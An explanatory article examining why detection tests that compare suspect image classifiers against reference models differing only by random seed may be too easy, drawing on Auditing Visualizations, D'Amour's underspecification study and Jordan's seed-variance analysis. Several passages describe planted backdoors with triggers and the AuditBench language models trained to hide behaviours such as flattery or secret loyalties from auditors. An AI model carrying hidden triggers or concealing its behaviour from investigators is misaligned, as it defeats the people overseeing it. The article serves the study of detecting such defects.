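# Why reference models that differ only by random seed make anomaly detection tests easy

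## The claim and the terms it uses

In neural network research, a detection test evaluates methods for noticing when something is wrong with a trained model. Researchers train some models to behave abnormally and others in the ordinary way, then check whether a method can tell the two groups apart. The ordinary models form the reference set. If they are nearly identical, even a small oddity in another model will stand out, which makes the test easier. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) ran a test of this kind on image classifiers in *Auditing Visualizations* and raised this concern about their own work. Their ordinary models differed only by random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during a training run. Real models differ in many more ways, so the test was probably easier than the real task.

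### Photographs, networks and training runs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that it has 14,197,122 images, filed under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words. When researchers say a model was trained on ImageNet, they usually mean a smaller part, used in an annual contest that began in 2010. Its photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and people gave each a label from a list of 1,000 categories.

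The contest is over. Entrants could name five categories per photograph, and the winner's error rate by that measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the classification track was retired that year. ImageNet is still useful for studying training, because a research group can train dozens of models on it and compare them.

Such studies often use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family it belongs to. He, Zhang and colleagues had noticed that ordinary networks got worse past a certain depth. Their plain 34-layer network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one, even on the training images. To fix this, they added a shortcut around every few layers. A block of layers that receives x and computes F(x) passes on F(x) + x, so the layers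 only have to learn a correction to x. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network made fewer errors than the 18-layer one. The last layer of a ResNet produces 1,000 numbers, one per category, and the category with the largest number is the model's answer.

A training run starts with random values for the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of images, compares the network's outputs with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. He and colleagues used batches of 256 images and up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through their training set of 1.28 million images. On each pass, the program resizes every image at random, cuts out a random square, and sometimes flips it left to right, so the images differ from one pass to the next.

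### What the random seed controls

That procedure uses chance at several points, which a computer supplies with a formula that generates a series of numbers that look random. The seed is the formula's starting point. The same seed produces the same series, so a researcher can repeat the whole run if everything else about the computing environment stays the same, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) cautions. For a ResNet-50, the seed determines the starting weights, the order in which the images arrive, and the random changes to each image.

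Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, defines a training configuration as everything a training run needs apart from the seed: the dataset, architecture, optimisation algorithm and all other settings. Two models differ only by seed if they came from the same configuration.

In practice, two runs with the same seed may still produce different models, because software for graphics processors often performs low-level operations in a way that is faster but varies from run to run. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that in one widely used library, researchers can turn this variation off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%, but cannot control it with a seed. This hardly matters here, because the variation adds randomness of the same kind as changing the seed. Jordan repeated an experiment in which changing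 even a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between models as changing the seed, although the result depended on how long training lasted. Seeds that are close in value do not produce more similar models, so the model from seed 8 is no more like the model from seed 7 than the model from seed 5,000 is.

Validation accuracy is the share of held-out images that a trained model classifies correctly. These images come from the same distribution as the training images but are not used in training. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs. A stress test is an evaluation on inputs altered or chosen to differ from the training data. ImageNet-C, for instance, adds pixelation, simulated snow and other damage to the validation photographs at several strengths. ObjectNet is a set of new, crowdsourced photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings.

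Both are needed because models with the same validation accuracy can perform differently on a stress test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that are equally good on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. To look for underspecification, they trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Denain and Steinhardt later used the results.

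### Why researchers plant abnormal models

The standard example of an abnormal model is one with a backdoor, which someone has trained or later altered to work properly until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) define a backdoored model as one that outputs the correct label y for a clean image x, but outputs t, a label the attacker chose, when the trigger is added to the same image. One of the earliest backdoor attacks used a small white square as the trigger. Held-out photographs do not contain the square, so a backdoored model can have excellent validation accuracy, and anyone who downloads models from strangers has reason to want another way to check them.

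Testing such a method requires models already known to be abnormal, and these are hard to come by. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) write in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings, so they make backdoored models and study those. Because researchers plant the backdoors themselves, they know which models a detector should flag. Yu and colleagues assembled more than 5,000 backdoored models and found that their scanner caught 97.17% of the backdoors while raising a false alarm on 0.95% of clean models. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the catch rate, since a scanner that flagged every model would catch 100% of the backdoors. A detection test therefore needs normal models too, and whoever designs the test has to choose them.

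People do the same with language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The most useful extra tool raised that to 58.0%. Most of the improvement was on models trained on documents about their behaviour. The improvement was modest on models trained on example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also been through the tougher of two kinds of training against confession.

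The difficulty of a detection test therefore depends a good deal on how its designers made the abnormal models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of this carries over to abnormalities that nobody planted. Denain and Steinhardt had a separate concern, the choice of the normal models.

### The same difference in two crowds

A factory makes loaves of bread that average 800 grams, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3 grams. If one of its loaves weighs 830 grams, it is ten standard deviations above the average, and someone should check the machine. Home-baked loaves at a village fair also average 800 grams, but with a standard deviation of 60 grams. Among them, the same 30-gram difference is only half a standard deviation, and nobody would think the loaf unusual.

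An anomaly score is the suspect model's average distance from the reference models, divided by the average distance among the reference models. How distance is measured depends on the method under test. When the reference models are closer together, the divisor is smaller, so a suspect model at the same average distance from them gets a higher score.

The models in a seed-only reference set share data, architecture and training settings and differ only by random seed, so an anomalous model is easy to spot among them. Someone checking a downloaded model would seldom have a dozen others made by the same people with the same settings. More likely they would have whatever comparable models other teams had released. Those models would have different architectures and training recipes, and the many harmless differences among them would make an anomaly harder to spot.

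### Abnormal models and abnormal inputs

The seed argument is about testing whether a model is corrupt. It does not apply to another task that is also called "anomaly detection", which is to take a backdoored model as given and try to catch the images that trigger the backdoor. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) calls these two tasks model-level and input-level detection, and treats inspecting the model as the first step and screening its inputs as the second.

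Keenan and colleagues' method detects abnormal inputs. They start with one model and a set of trusted inputs on which it behaves normally. When a new input arrives, they make many small random changes to the model's weights and check whether its errors on the new input rise and fall with its errors on the trusted ones. If they don't, the model is probably processing the new input in an unusual way, and the method flags it. Because the method compares inputs to a single model, it has no reference models that could be too similar to each other. Denain and Steinhardt studied detecting abnormal inputs and detecting abnormal models as separate tasks, and their caveat about seeds applies to detecting abnormal models.

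### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The reference models differ from one another only by random seed.
2. Changing the seed barely changes a model's accuracy, on validation images or on stress tests.
3. So the reference models are alike in whatever the test measures.
4. An anomalous model therefore stands out from them more than it would from realistic models, which also vary in architecture and training settings.
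5. So passing the test is weak evidence that a method works, and failing it is strong evidence that the method does not.

Denain and Steinhardt make this argument in one short paragraph near the end of their paper, as a caveat about their own test, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory. It is still worth examining because many detection tests could have the same weakness, and because the steps in the argument are of very different kinds.

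The reference models differ only by seed because Denain and Steinhardt built the test that way. Their claim that seeds barely affect accuracy is empirical, and they support it by citing D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 models had accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.001 on validation images and at most 0.024 on the stress tests.

The third step, that the models are alike in whatever the test measures, does not appear in their paragraph, but the fourth step depends on it. It also looks like the weakest of the five. Two models with the same accuracy can behave differently. If each gets 76 photographs out of 100 right, they could, in the extreme case, make their mistakes on entirely different photographs, and then on 48 of the 100 one model would be right and the other wrong. The test also uses transparency methods, which produce pictures or other descriptions of what goes on inside a network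 rather than measuring its accuracy, and equal accuracy does not guarantee that two networks are similar inside.

The last step depends on what an easy test can show. If good and bad methods would both pass, passing does little to tell them apart, but a method that fails the easy version is unlikely to pass a harder one. Caveats normally weaken a paper's findings, but Denain and Steinhardt's main finding was that existing methods struggled with the subtler planted abnormalities. If the test was easy, that result reflects even worse on the methods than it first appears to.

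D'Amour and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. They had trained the 50 models to show that the seed, which hardly anyone thinks about, can substantially change stress-test performance. A standard deviation of 0.024 is small compared with the gap between a working classifier and a broken one, but it is more than twenty times the standard deviation on ordinary validation images.

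## The detection test on 24 abnormal ImageNet models

Denain and Steinhardt tested whether pictures of a network's inner workings can show that the network is abnormal. They compared 24 anomalous ResNet-50s with 12 reference models that differed from one another only by random seed, using five methods of making the pictures. All five methods detected the models whose training had badly hurt their accuracy, but an accuracy check would also have caught those. Results on the other models were much less consistent.

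### Earlier tests of explanation methods

A saliency map marks the parts of a photograph that most affected a network's answer. Such maps are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct one looks like. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird seems right, but the network may have been relying on the sky.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided this problem by damaging the network and seeing whether the map changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two of their checks. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layers and working back towards the input. In the other, they trained a network on random labels, from which it could learn nothing meaningful. If the map still highlights the bird after either change, it is of little use for understanding the network. One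 method multiplies each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Its maps grew noisier as the weights became random, but the outline of the bird never disappeared. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods depended on neither the model nor its training data. They compared these methods to edge detectors, which can trace the outline of a bird without a trained network.

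In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted more realistic defects than random weights. They trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. The saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds, but when 54 people used maps to decide whether dog-breed classifiers were fit to sell, they were unsure about the one with the background defect. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant they would definitely recommend the model, people who saw maps from the Integrated Gradients method gave both the defective model and the normal model a median of 3.

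The idea of using differences between seeds as a baseline came from research on measuring how similar two networks are internally. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared several measures of the distance between networks' activations, the numbers a layer computes when the network receives an input. They argued that a good measure should respond only to changes that affect what a network can do. They called a change detectable if it moved the activations further than the distance between networks that differed only by random initialization.

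They then damaged BERT, a language model, by deleting more and more of the directions in which its last layer's activations varied, starting with the least important. CKA, a popular measure, detected the damage only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Another measure, PWCCA, detected the damage after they had deleted about 55% of the directions, when accuracy was still 75%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two models that differed only by seed as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model.

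Ding and colleagues first treated differences between seeds as noise, but later qualified that assumption. They studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained further on one language task with different seeds. The distances between these models partly predicted the differences in their accuracy on a stress test, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57. So at least some of the internal variation between seeds corresponded to real differences in behaviour. But for 100 small image classifiers trained from scratch with different seeds, the correlations were only 0.06 and 0.04.

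Near the end of that paper, Ding and colleagues suggested testing other transparency tools on models with built-in backdoors. They called this a counter-audit because it would use models to audit the tools meant for auditing models. Two of the three authors, Denain and Steinhardt, published such a test the following year. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark for similarity measures, distinguishes tests grounded "by prediction" from tests grounded "by design". Ding and colleagues had mostly used the first kind, checking internal distances against differences in accuracy. A test grounded by design starts with groups of models built to be alike within each group and different across groups, then checks whether a measure can separate the groups. Denain and Steinhardt's detection test is of this second kind, and its seed-only reference set is the group of models that are supposed to be alike.

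### The 24 abnormal models

The anomalous models fall into seven categories. Three of them contain the stark anomalies, the ones that clearly lower ordinary validation accuracy:

- *Randomized smoothing.* The training images have random noise added to every pixel. The purpose is to get a classifier whose answers provably stay the same when an image changes slightly, but it does worse on clean photographs.
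- *Adversarial training.* At each step, a search procedure makes small changes to the training images, chosen to cause mistakes, and the network learns from the altered images. A limit on the size of the changes sets the strength of the training, and stronger training generally costs more accuracy.
- *Stylized training.* An algorithm repaints the photographs in the style of various paintings. This scrambles textures such as fur and bark, so the network has to learn from shapes, and it becomes less accurate on normal photographs, where texture is a useful clue.

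The other four categories hold the subtle anomalies, which mostly change behaviour on a few inputs or on unusual ones:

- *Backdoors.* The model gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is in the image.
- *Spurious cues.* The training images contain an added mark that tends to go with the correct label, so the model learns to rely on the mark as well as on the photograph.
- *Blurred faces.* The model learns from a version of ImageNet in which people's faces are blurred. Few of the 1,000 categories have anything to do with faces, so this has little effect on accuracy.
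- *A missing class.* The training set has no images from one category, and the model never learns to give that answer.

A missing class barely changes a model's overall accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so getting all 50 wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is no more than the standard deviation across D'Amour and colleagues' seeds, so overall accuracy can't distinguish a missing class from an unlucky seed, though a breakdown by class would reveal it immediately.

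### Five ways to picture a network

All five methods take a model and a photograph and produce a picture.

Guided Backpropagation starts at the output for one category and works backwards through the layers to the pixels, discarding negative signals. The result looks like a line drawing of whatever is in the photograph.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, often a black image, and fades it into the photograph. At each stage it measures the gradient of the model's output with respect to every pixel. A pixel's score is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the difference between its final and baseline values. For baseline b, photograph x and output F, pixel i gets (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the path from b to x.

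Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which represents the photograph as a coarse grid of features. It weights each feature by how strongly that feature pushes the output towards the chosen category, then adds the weighted features into a blurry heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heat map by the Guided Backpropagation picture, keeping the picture's fine lines only where the heat map is strong.

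To make a caricature of a photograph, an optimisation program starts with noise and adjusts it until it produces an exaggerated version of the photograph's activations at some layer. If that layer responds to fur and pointed ears, the caricature will be full of them.

There was already reason to doubt one of these methods, Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2020 that a group of methods that alter the backward pass and keep only positive contributions gives the same maps regardless of the later layers' weights. Guided Backpropagation works this way, so an anomaly confined to the later layers should hardly affect its maps.

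### Measuring the distance between two pictures

To compare a suspect model with the reference models, Denain and Steinhardt needed to measure how different two pictures are. Subtracting one picture from the other pixel by pixel works badly because a line drawing shifted two pixels to the left looks the same to a person, but almost every line no longer overlaps with the original.

They used LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Zhang and colleagues had found that the activations inside image classifiers match human judgments of similarity much better than the older formulas do. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to spot computer-generated images, sets out the calculation:

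1. Feed both pictures through a network already trained on ImageNet.
2. Record the activations at several layers, five of them if the network is VGG16.
3. Scale each channel of each layer by a weight learned from human judgments, and take the difference between the two pictures.
4. Average the differences over the whole picture at each layer, then add up the layers.

There are three versions, based on the networks AlexNet, VGG16 and SqueezeNet. Denain and Steinhardt's main results use AlexNet.

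The test result therefore also depends on a third network, LPIPS, which was tuned to rate similarity as people do, not to pick up the differences between saliency maps that matter for finding a backdoor. When a method fails the detection test, the images may have contained no sign of the anomaly, or LPIPS may have given that sign little weight.

### From 50 photographs to a verdict

For each method, Denain and Steinhardt used every model to make pictures from the same 50 photographs. They calculated anomaly scores for the suspect model and each reference model on every photograph, then averaged each model's 50 scores. A suspect counted as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference model.

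No person looks at the pictures in this test. This makes it more lenient than the test with 54 human judges, because a program can pick up consistent differences too faint for anyone to see. Without a human viewer, a detection also shows only that the model's pictures are unusual, not what is wrong.

The photographs were ordinary ones sampled from ImageNet, so they did not contain a backdoor's trigger. To catch a backdoored model, a method had to detect some side effect of the backdoor on images where the model behaved normally. A missing class posed a similar problem. In a random sample of 50 photographs from 1,000 categories, the chance of getting one from the missing category is about 5%. In most samples, the method would have to detect that a model which had never seen, say, a harmonica produced slightly odd pictures of dogs and teapots.

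### What the methods caught

The two methods that differed most on backdoors were Integrated Gradients and Caricatures. The table gives the share of anomalous models that each detected, with AlexNet as the network inside LPIPS.

| Type of abnormal training | Integrated Gradients | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 100% | 100% |
| Stylized training | 100% | 100% |
| Strong adversarial training | 100% | 100% |
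| Backdoors | 17% | 100% |
| Spurious cues | 100% | 25% |
| Blurred faces | 0% | 0% |
| Missing class | 0% | 0% |

Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM gave the same results as these two in the first three and last two rows. On backdoors, their results fell within the range of 17% to 100%.

The perfect scores at the top of the table are the least useful, because the models with those scores misclassify noticeably more photographs. A person with a labelled validation set could discover that in a few minutes. Transparency methods are meant to find problems that such a check would miss, and on those problems the results were mixed or bad.

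The middle rows show that neither method is better overall. Caricatures alone would catch every backdoored model but miss most of the models with spurious cues, and Integrated Gradients alone would do nearly the reverse. Using both would catch every model in the two categories, although each extra method could also raise a false alarm about a normal model. The percentages come from only 24 models spread over seven categories. A rate of 17% is one detection in six models, and 25% is one in four, so a single model could change either figure a great deal.

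The zeros at the bottom depend partly on which network LPIPS uses. When Denain and Steinhardt replaced AlexNet with VGG or SqueezeNet, at least one method detected at least one of the models with blurred faces or a missing class. Some of the pictures must therefore have contained traces of these anomalies that the AlexNet version did not register. This doesn't help much in practice, because someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which version to trust.

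The public archive for *Auditing Visualizations* contains the weights of all 36 models, the photographs, the pictures that each method produced and the anomaly scores, so other researchers can check the results. Anyone who suspects that the reference models are too alike could score the same 24 anomalous models against a more varied group.

### Finding the images that set off the anomaly

After a method flags a model, the next step is to find which inputs the model mishandles. Denain and Steinhardt called this task localization. For each anomalous model, they collected normal images and abnormal ones, such as photographs with the backdoor trigger added, and checked whether the model's pictures were more unusual on the abnormal images.

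The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Only 31% of the values were above 0.7, while 54% were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to guessing. However, some values for the backdoored models were 0.94 or higher.

This result is worse than it may seem, because localization is in one respect easier than detection. The trigger never appeared in the detection test, but here it was in the image and changing the model's answer. A saliency map is supposed to show what the answer depended on, so it should help most here.

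Methods that don't use pictures have since done much better on backdoors. Keenan and colleagues' weight-changing technique had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every type of language-model backdoor they tried. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models and the kind of data were different, but they suggest that the weak results in 2022 were due more to the pictures than to any general difficulty in recognising a triggered backdoor.

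### Later tests with planted defects

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites Denain and Steinhardt's test and points out the practical drawback that it requires training several models. The paper's alternative needs only one, a ResNet-50 in which the researchers planted 12 backdoors. The triggers were things a person would recognise, such as a smiley-face sticker, the texture of jellybeans or a real fork somewhere in the photograph. The backdoors lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

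For the sticker-type triggers, the researchers knew exactly which pixels mattered, so they could check whether a saliency map highlighted those pixels. They tried 16 methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and used a simple edge detector as the baseline. The only method that consistently beat the baseline was occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

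Casper and colleagues also tested tools that generate images from scratch to reveal what a network responds to. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the correct trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with the output of all nine tools together. No tool helped much with triggers based on texture or style. Casper and colleagues added that real defects may be much harder to find, since planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's output.

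This test has no reference set, so it avoids the problem of reference models being too alike. It measures whether a tool helps someone find a defect in a model already known to have one. But because it also has no normal models, it can't measure how often the tool would make a normal model look suspicious.

Recent work on language models has also mostly tested tools without a group of normal models for the abnormal one to stand out from. *Would this change your answer?* describes the usual format, the auditing game, in which an automated investigator tries to work out a model's hidden behaviour. Researchers score a tool by how much better the investigator does with it than without it on the same model.

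The AuditBench study, which does not cite Denain and Steinhardt, used this format. The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator included five that inspect or alter a model's internals. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been through the milder training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had been through the tougher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and then received the tougher training, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose abnormal models all come from one training configuration can create false confidence in a tool. In Denain and Steinhardt's test, the abnormal models came from seven kinds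 of training, but the normal models all came from the same configuration.

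## How much the random seed changes accuracy

As evidence, Denain and Steinhardt cited two figures from D'Amour and colleagues for the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds: 0.001 on validation images and at most 0.024 on ImageNet-C. Later studies confirmed the 0.001, and one found that most of it is noise from testing on a limited number of photographs. The 0.024 is a real effect of the seed, but it is the largest of several figures, and most of the others are much smaller.

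### Two thermometers

Suppose someone trains a very small model to estimate the temperature of a room from two thermometers. The model multiplies the readings a and b by two adjustable weights and adds the results to get w₁a + w₂b. The thermometers always agree, so any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect answers. The random seed sets the starting weights, which determine the pair the model ends up with. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the model's error times the reading, and since the readings are equal, both weights change by the same amount. Training therefore never changes the difference between them.

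Suppose two models estimate a room's temperature by taking a weighted average of two thermometers on the same wall. One uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other uses 0.9 and 0.1. More readings from that wall can't distinguish the models, because the thermometers always agree. But if someone moves the second thermometer outdoors, where it is 0 degrees, while the room stays at 20, the first model gives 10 degrees and the second gives 18.

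This is a small example of underspecification. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from a structural mismatch between the training data and the world. If someone replaced both thermometers with ones that read two degrees too high, every model would be two degrees out, whatever its seed. Retraining with new seeds helps to tell the two problems apart, because the models' errors will be similar if the cause is a mismatch but will differ if it is underspecification.

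### Fifty ResNets and thirty larger models

D'Amour and colleagues ran this check on two kinds of image classifier. Besides the 50 ResNet-50s, they fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network already trained on 300 million images. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task, in this case ImageNet. For the BiT copies, the seed varied only during fine-tuning (D'Amour and Heller, 2021, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*), so they had most of their training in common.

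The team then tested the models on ObjectNet and on four types of image corruption from ImageNet-C, each at the highest of five severity levels. The table shows the models' mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 seeds | BiT, 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
| Pixelated | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
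| Altered contrast | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| Motion blur | 0.100 (0.007) | 0.515 (0.008) |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 (0.003) | 0.723 (0.002) |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 (0.002) | 0.520 (0.005) |

In *Auditing Visualizations*, accuracy varies between seeds by at most 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, across the four kinds of image damage in the table. That maximum is for ResNet-50 on pixelated images. ImageNet-C has 15 standard kinds of damage, and accuracy could vary more on one of the others.

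The 2.4-point standard deviation on pixelated images is about 22 times the standard deviation on validation images, which is 0.11 points. It is also about 12% of the models' mean accuracy on pixelated images, which is only 19.7%. If the 50 accuracies follow a bell curve, the best model should get roughly 25% of pixelated images right and the worst roughly 14%, a gap of about 11 points. The same calculation gives a gap of half a point on validation images.

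Most of the other figures are much smaller. A new seed changes a ResNet-50's accuracy about twice as much on ObjectNet as on validation images, and about three times as much on images with altered brightness. Across seeds, accuracy varies most on pixelated images for ResNet-50 and on images with altered contrast for BiT. With its extra training on 300 million images, BiT varies a third as much as ResNet-50 on pixelated images, but more than twice as much when contrast is altered.

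D'Amour and Heller write that accuracy on some corrupted images varied by "orders of magnitude more" than on ordinary ones. The standard deviation was 22 times as large, a little over one order of magnitude, so the phrase is accurate only for the variance (the standard deviation squared), which was nearly 500 times as large.

### Large by one yardstick, small by another

D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread on each stress test with the spread on ordinary validation images, and by that comparison 0.024 is large. A developer who trained all 50 models and looked only at validation accuracy would consider them interchangeable and might release any of them. The released model could be among the best or the worst on pixelated images, and the developer would not know which.

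Denain and Steinhardt compared the effect of changing the seed with the effect of changing the architecture and training settings. They gave no figure for the latter, but the table allows a rough estimate. BiT's mean accuracy on pixelated images is about 36 points higher than ResNet-50's, which is 15 times the 2.4 points that come from changing the seed. On ObjectNet the gap is 26 points, or 130 times the ResNet-50 seed standard deviation. BiT is an extreme comparison because it is so large and was trained on 300 million extra images. Still, the difference between these two well-known image classifiers is much larger than the seed effect, even where the seed effect is large compared with ordinary validation noise.

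So the same numbers can support both papers, and D'Amour and colleagues would probably accept the second comparison too. They call variation between seeds a "conservative indicator" of underspecification and write that it understates the problem. Changing the seed is about the smallest change possible to a training procedure. If even that changes how a model handles pixelated images, a new architecture or learning rate could change much more. Denain and Steinhardt's caveat rests on the same expectation.

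The argument's weakest step is inferring from the reference models' similar accuracy that their pictures are also similar, and the table does not support that inference. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the pictures are as close together as the models' validation scores or as spread out as their scores on pixelated images.

### Better models or luckier ones

The models differ even less than the small spread in their accuracy on validation images suggests. Two equally good models can score differently because one happens to do better on the particular images chosen, and a different set of images might reverse their order.

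Jordan measured how much of the spread is this kind of luck. The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. A small network trains on it so quickly that Jordan could repeat the same training run 60,000 times. The accuracies ranged over 1.4 percentage points, so some seeds looked clearly better than others. Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

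The luck averages out because a network's success on one picture is almost independent of its success on another. In one pair of test pictures, 36.2% of the networks got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two were fully independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, would be expected to get both right, and 21.83% did.

Jordan turned this into a way of separating luck from real differences:

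1. For each test image i, find εᵢ, the share of training runs that get it wrong.
2. Calculate how much accuracy would vary if every mistake were an independent coin flip with those odds. An image contributes εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If every run gets it right, that is 0, and if the runs are evenly split, it is 0.25, the maximum. With n images, the variance from luck is the sum of these contributions divided by n².
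3. Subtract this from the variance that the runs actually showed.
4. Multiply the remainder by n/(n − 1), a correction that hardly matters when n is 50,000.

The result is an unbiased estimate of how much the models' accuracy would vary on an endless supply of similar images. Although it uses the coin-flip calculation, it does not assume that mistakes are independent. If some runs produce better models, those models will avoid mistakes on many images at once, and the observed variance will be higher than the coin-flip calculation predicts. Jordan shows that the estimate equals the average covariance between mistakes on different images, a measure of how much they tend to occur together.

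Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s, which are smaller than ResNet-50s, on ImageNet. Their validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points, close to the 0.11 that D'Amour and colleagues found. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of the ResNet-18s' true accuracy was only 0.034 points, so about 8% of the variance in validation accuracy came from real differences between the models and the rest came from chance.

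Some variation in test accuracy is unavoidable even when every seed produces an equally good model. Jordan proved this for tasks with two categories, assuming that the trained networks are well calibrated as a group. For example, if 30% to 40% of the networks call certain pictures cats, then 30% to 40% of those pictures really are cats. The variance in test accuracy is then about the average error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-category tasks made from CIFAR-10 and found that it closely matched the measured values.

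This strengthens Denain and Steinhardt's evidence on ordinary images. If ResNet-50s behave like ResNet-18s, the real differences in accuracy are about a third of the 0.001 they cited. Their 12 reference models were probably almost equally good at classifying new photographs like those in ImageNet.

### Sketches, new photographs and pixelated images

Jordan also tested the 1,000 ResNet-18s on four other sets of images. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble the original ones as closely as possible. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar things, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The fourth was ObjectNet. These are the estimates of real variation, with luck removed:

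| Test images | Real standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The seed affects accuracy more as the images become less like the training photographs. On sketches, its real effect is more than seven times as large as on validation images. Jordan calculates that 50 training runs will on average include two models whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one percentage point.

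Jordan does not claim to know why this happens, but the results fit a theory that Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for much simpler models. When test inputs have features that never occurred in training, the model's response to them depends more on its starting weights. Similarly, the answer with one thermometer outdoors depended on the gap that the seed had left between the weights. New photographs similar to the training ones have few such features, so the seed has less influence.

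No seed did well on every test set. Accuracy on ObjectNet was unrelated to accuracy on sketches. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, had more than a negligible correlation, and even there one score accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other. D'Amour and Heller saw something similar with a single ResNet-50, whose position relative to the other models on one kind of damage was not a good guide to its position on the next.

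D'Amour and colleagues used a different method, a permutation test, to separate luck from real differences. They shuffled the answers among the models, which removes any real difference between them, and counted how often the shuffled results varied as much as the original ones. On the ImageNet validation set, the probability of getting such a large difference by luck was 0.203, so they had no good evidence that any of their ResNet-50s was better than the others. On ObjectNet it was 0.002, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

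This agrees with Jordan's results, although the two methods measure different things. The models may still differ in accuracy despite the probability of 0.203, because a real standard deviation of 0.034 points is easy to miss with 50 models, whereas Jordan had 1,000. The low probability for ObjectNet makes it very likely that the seed has some effect there, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, which Jordan estimates to be small, at 0.179 points.

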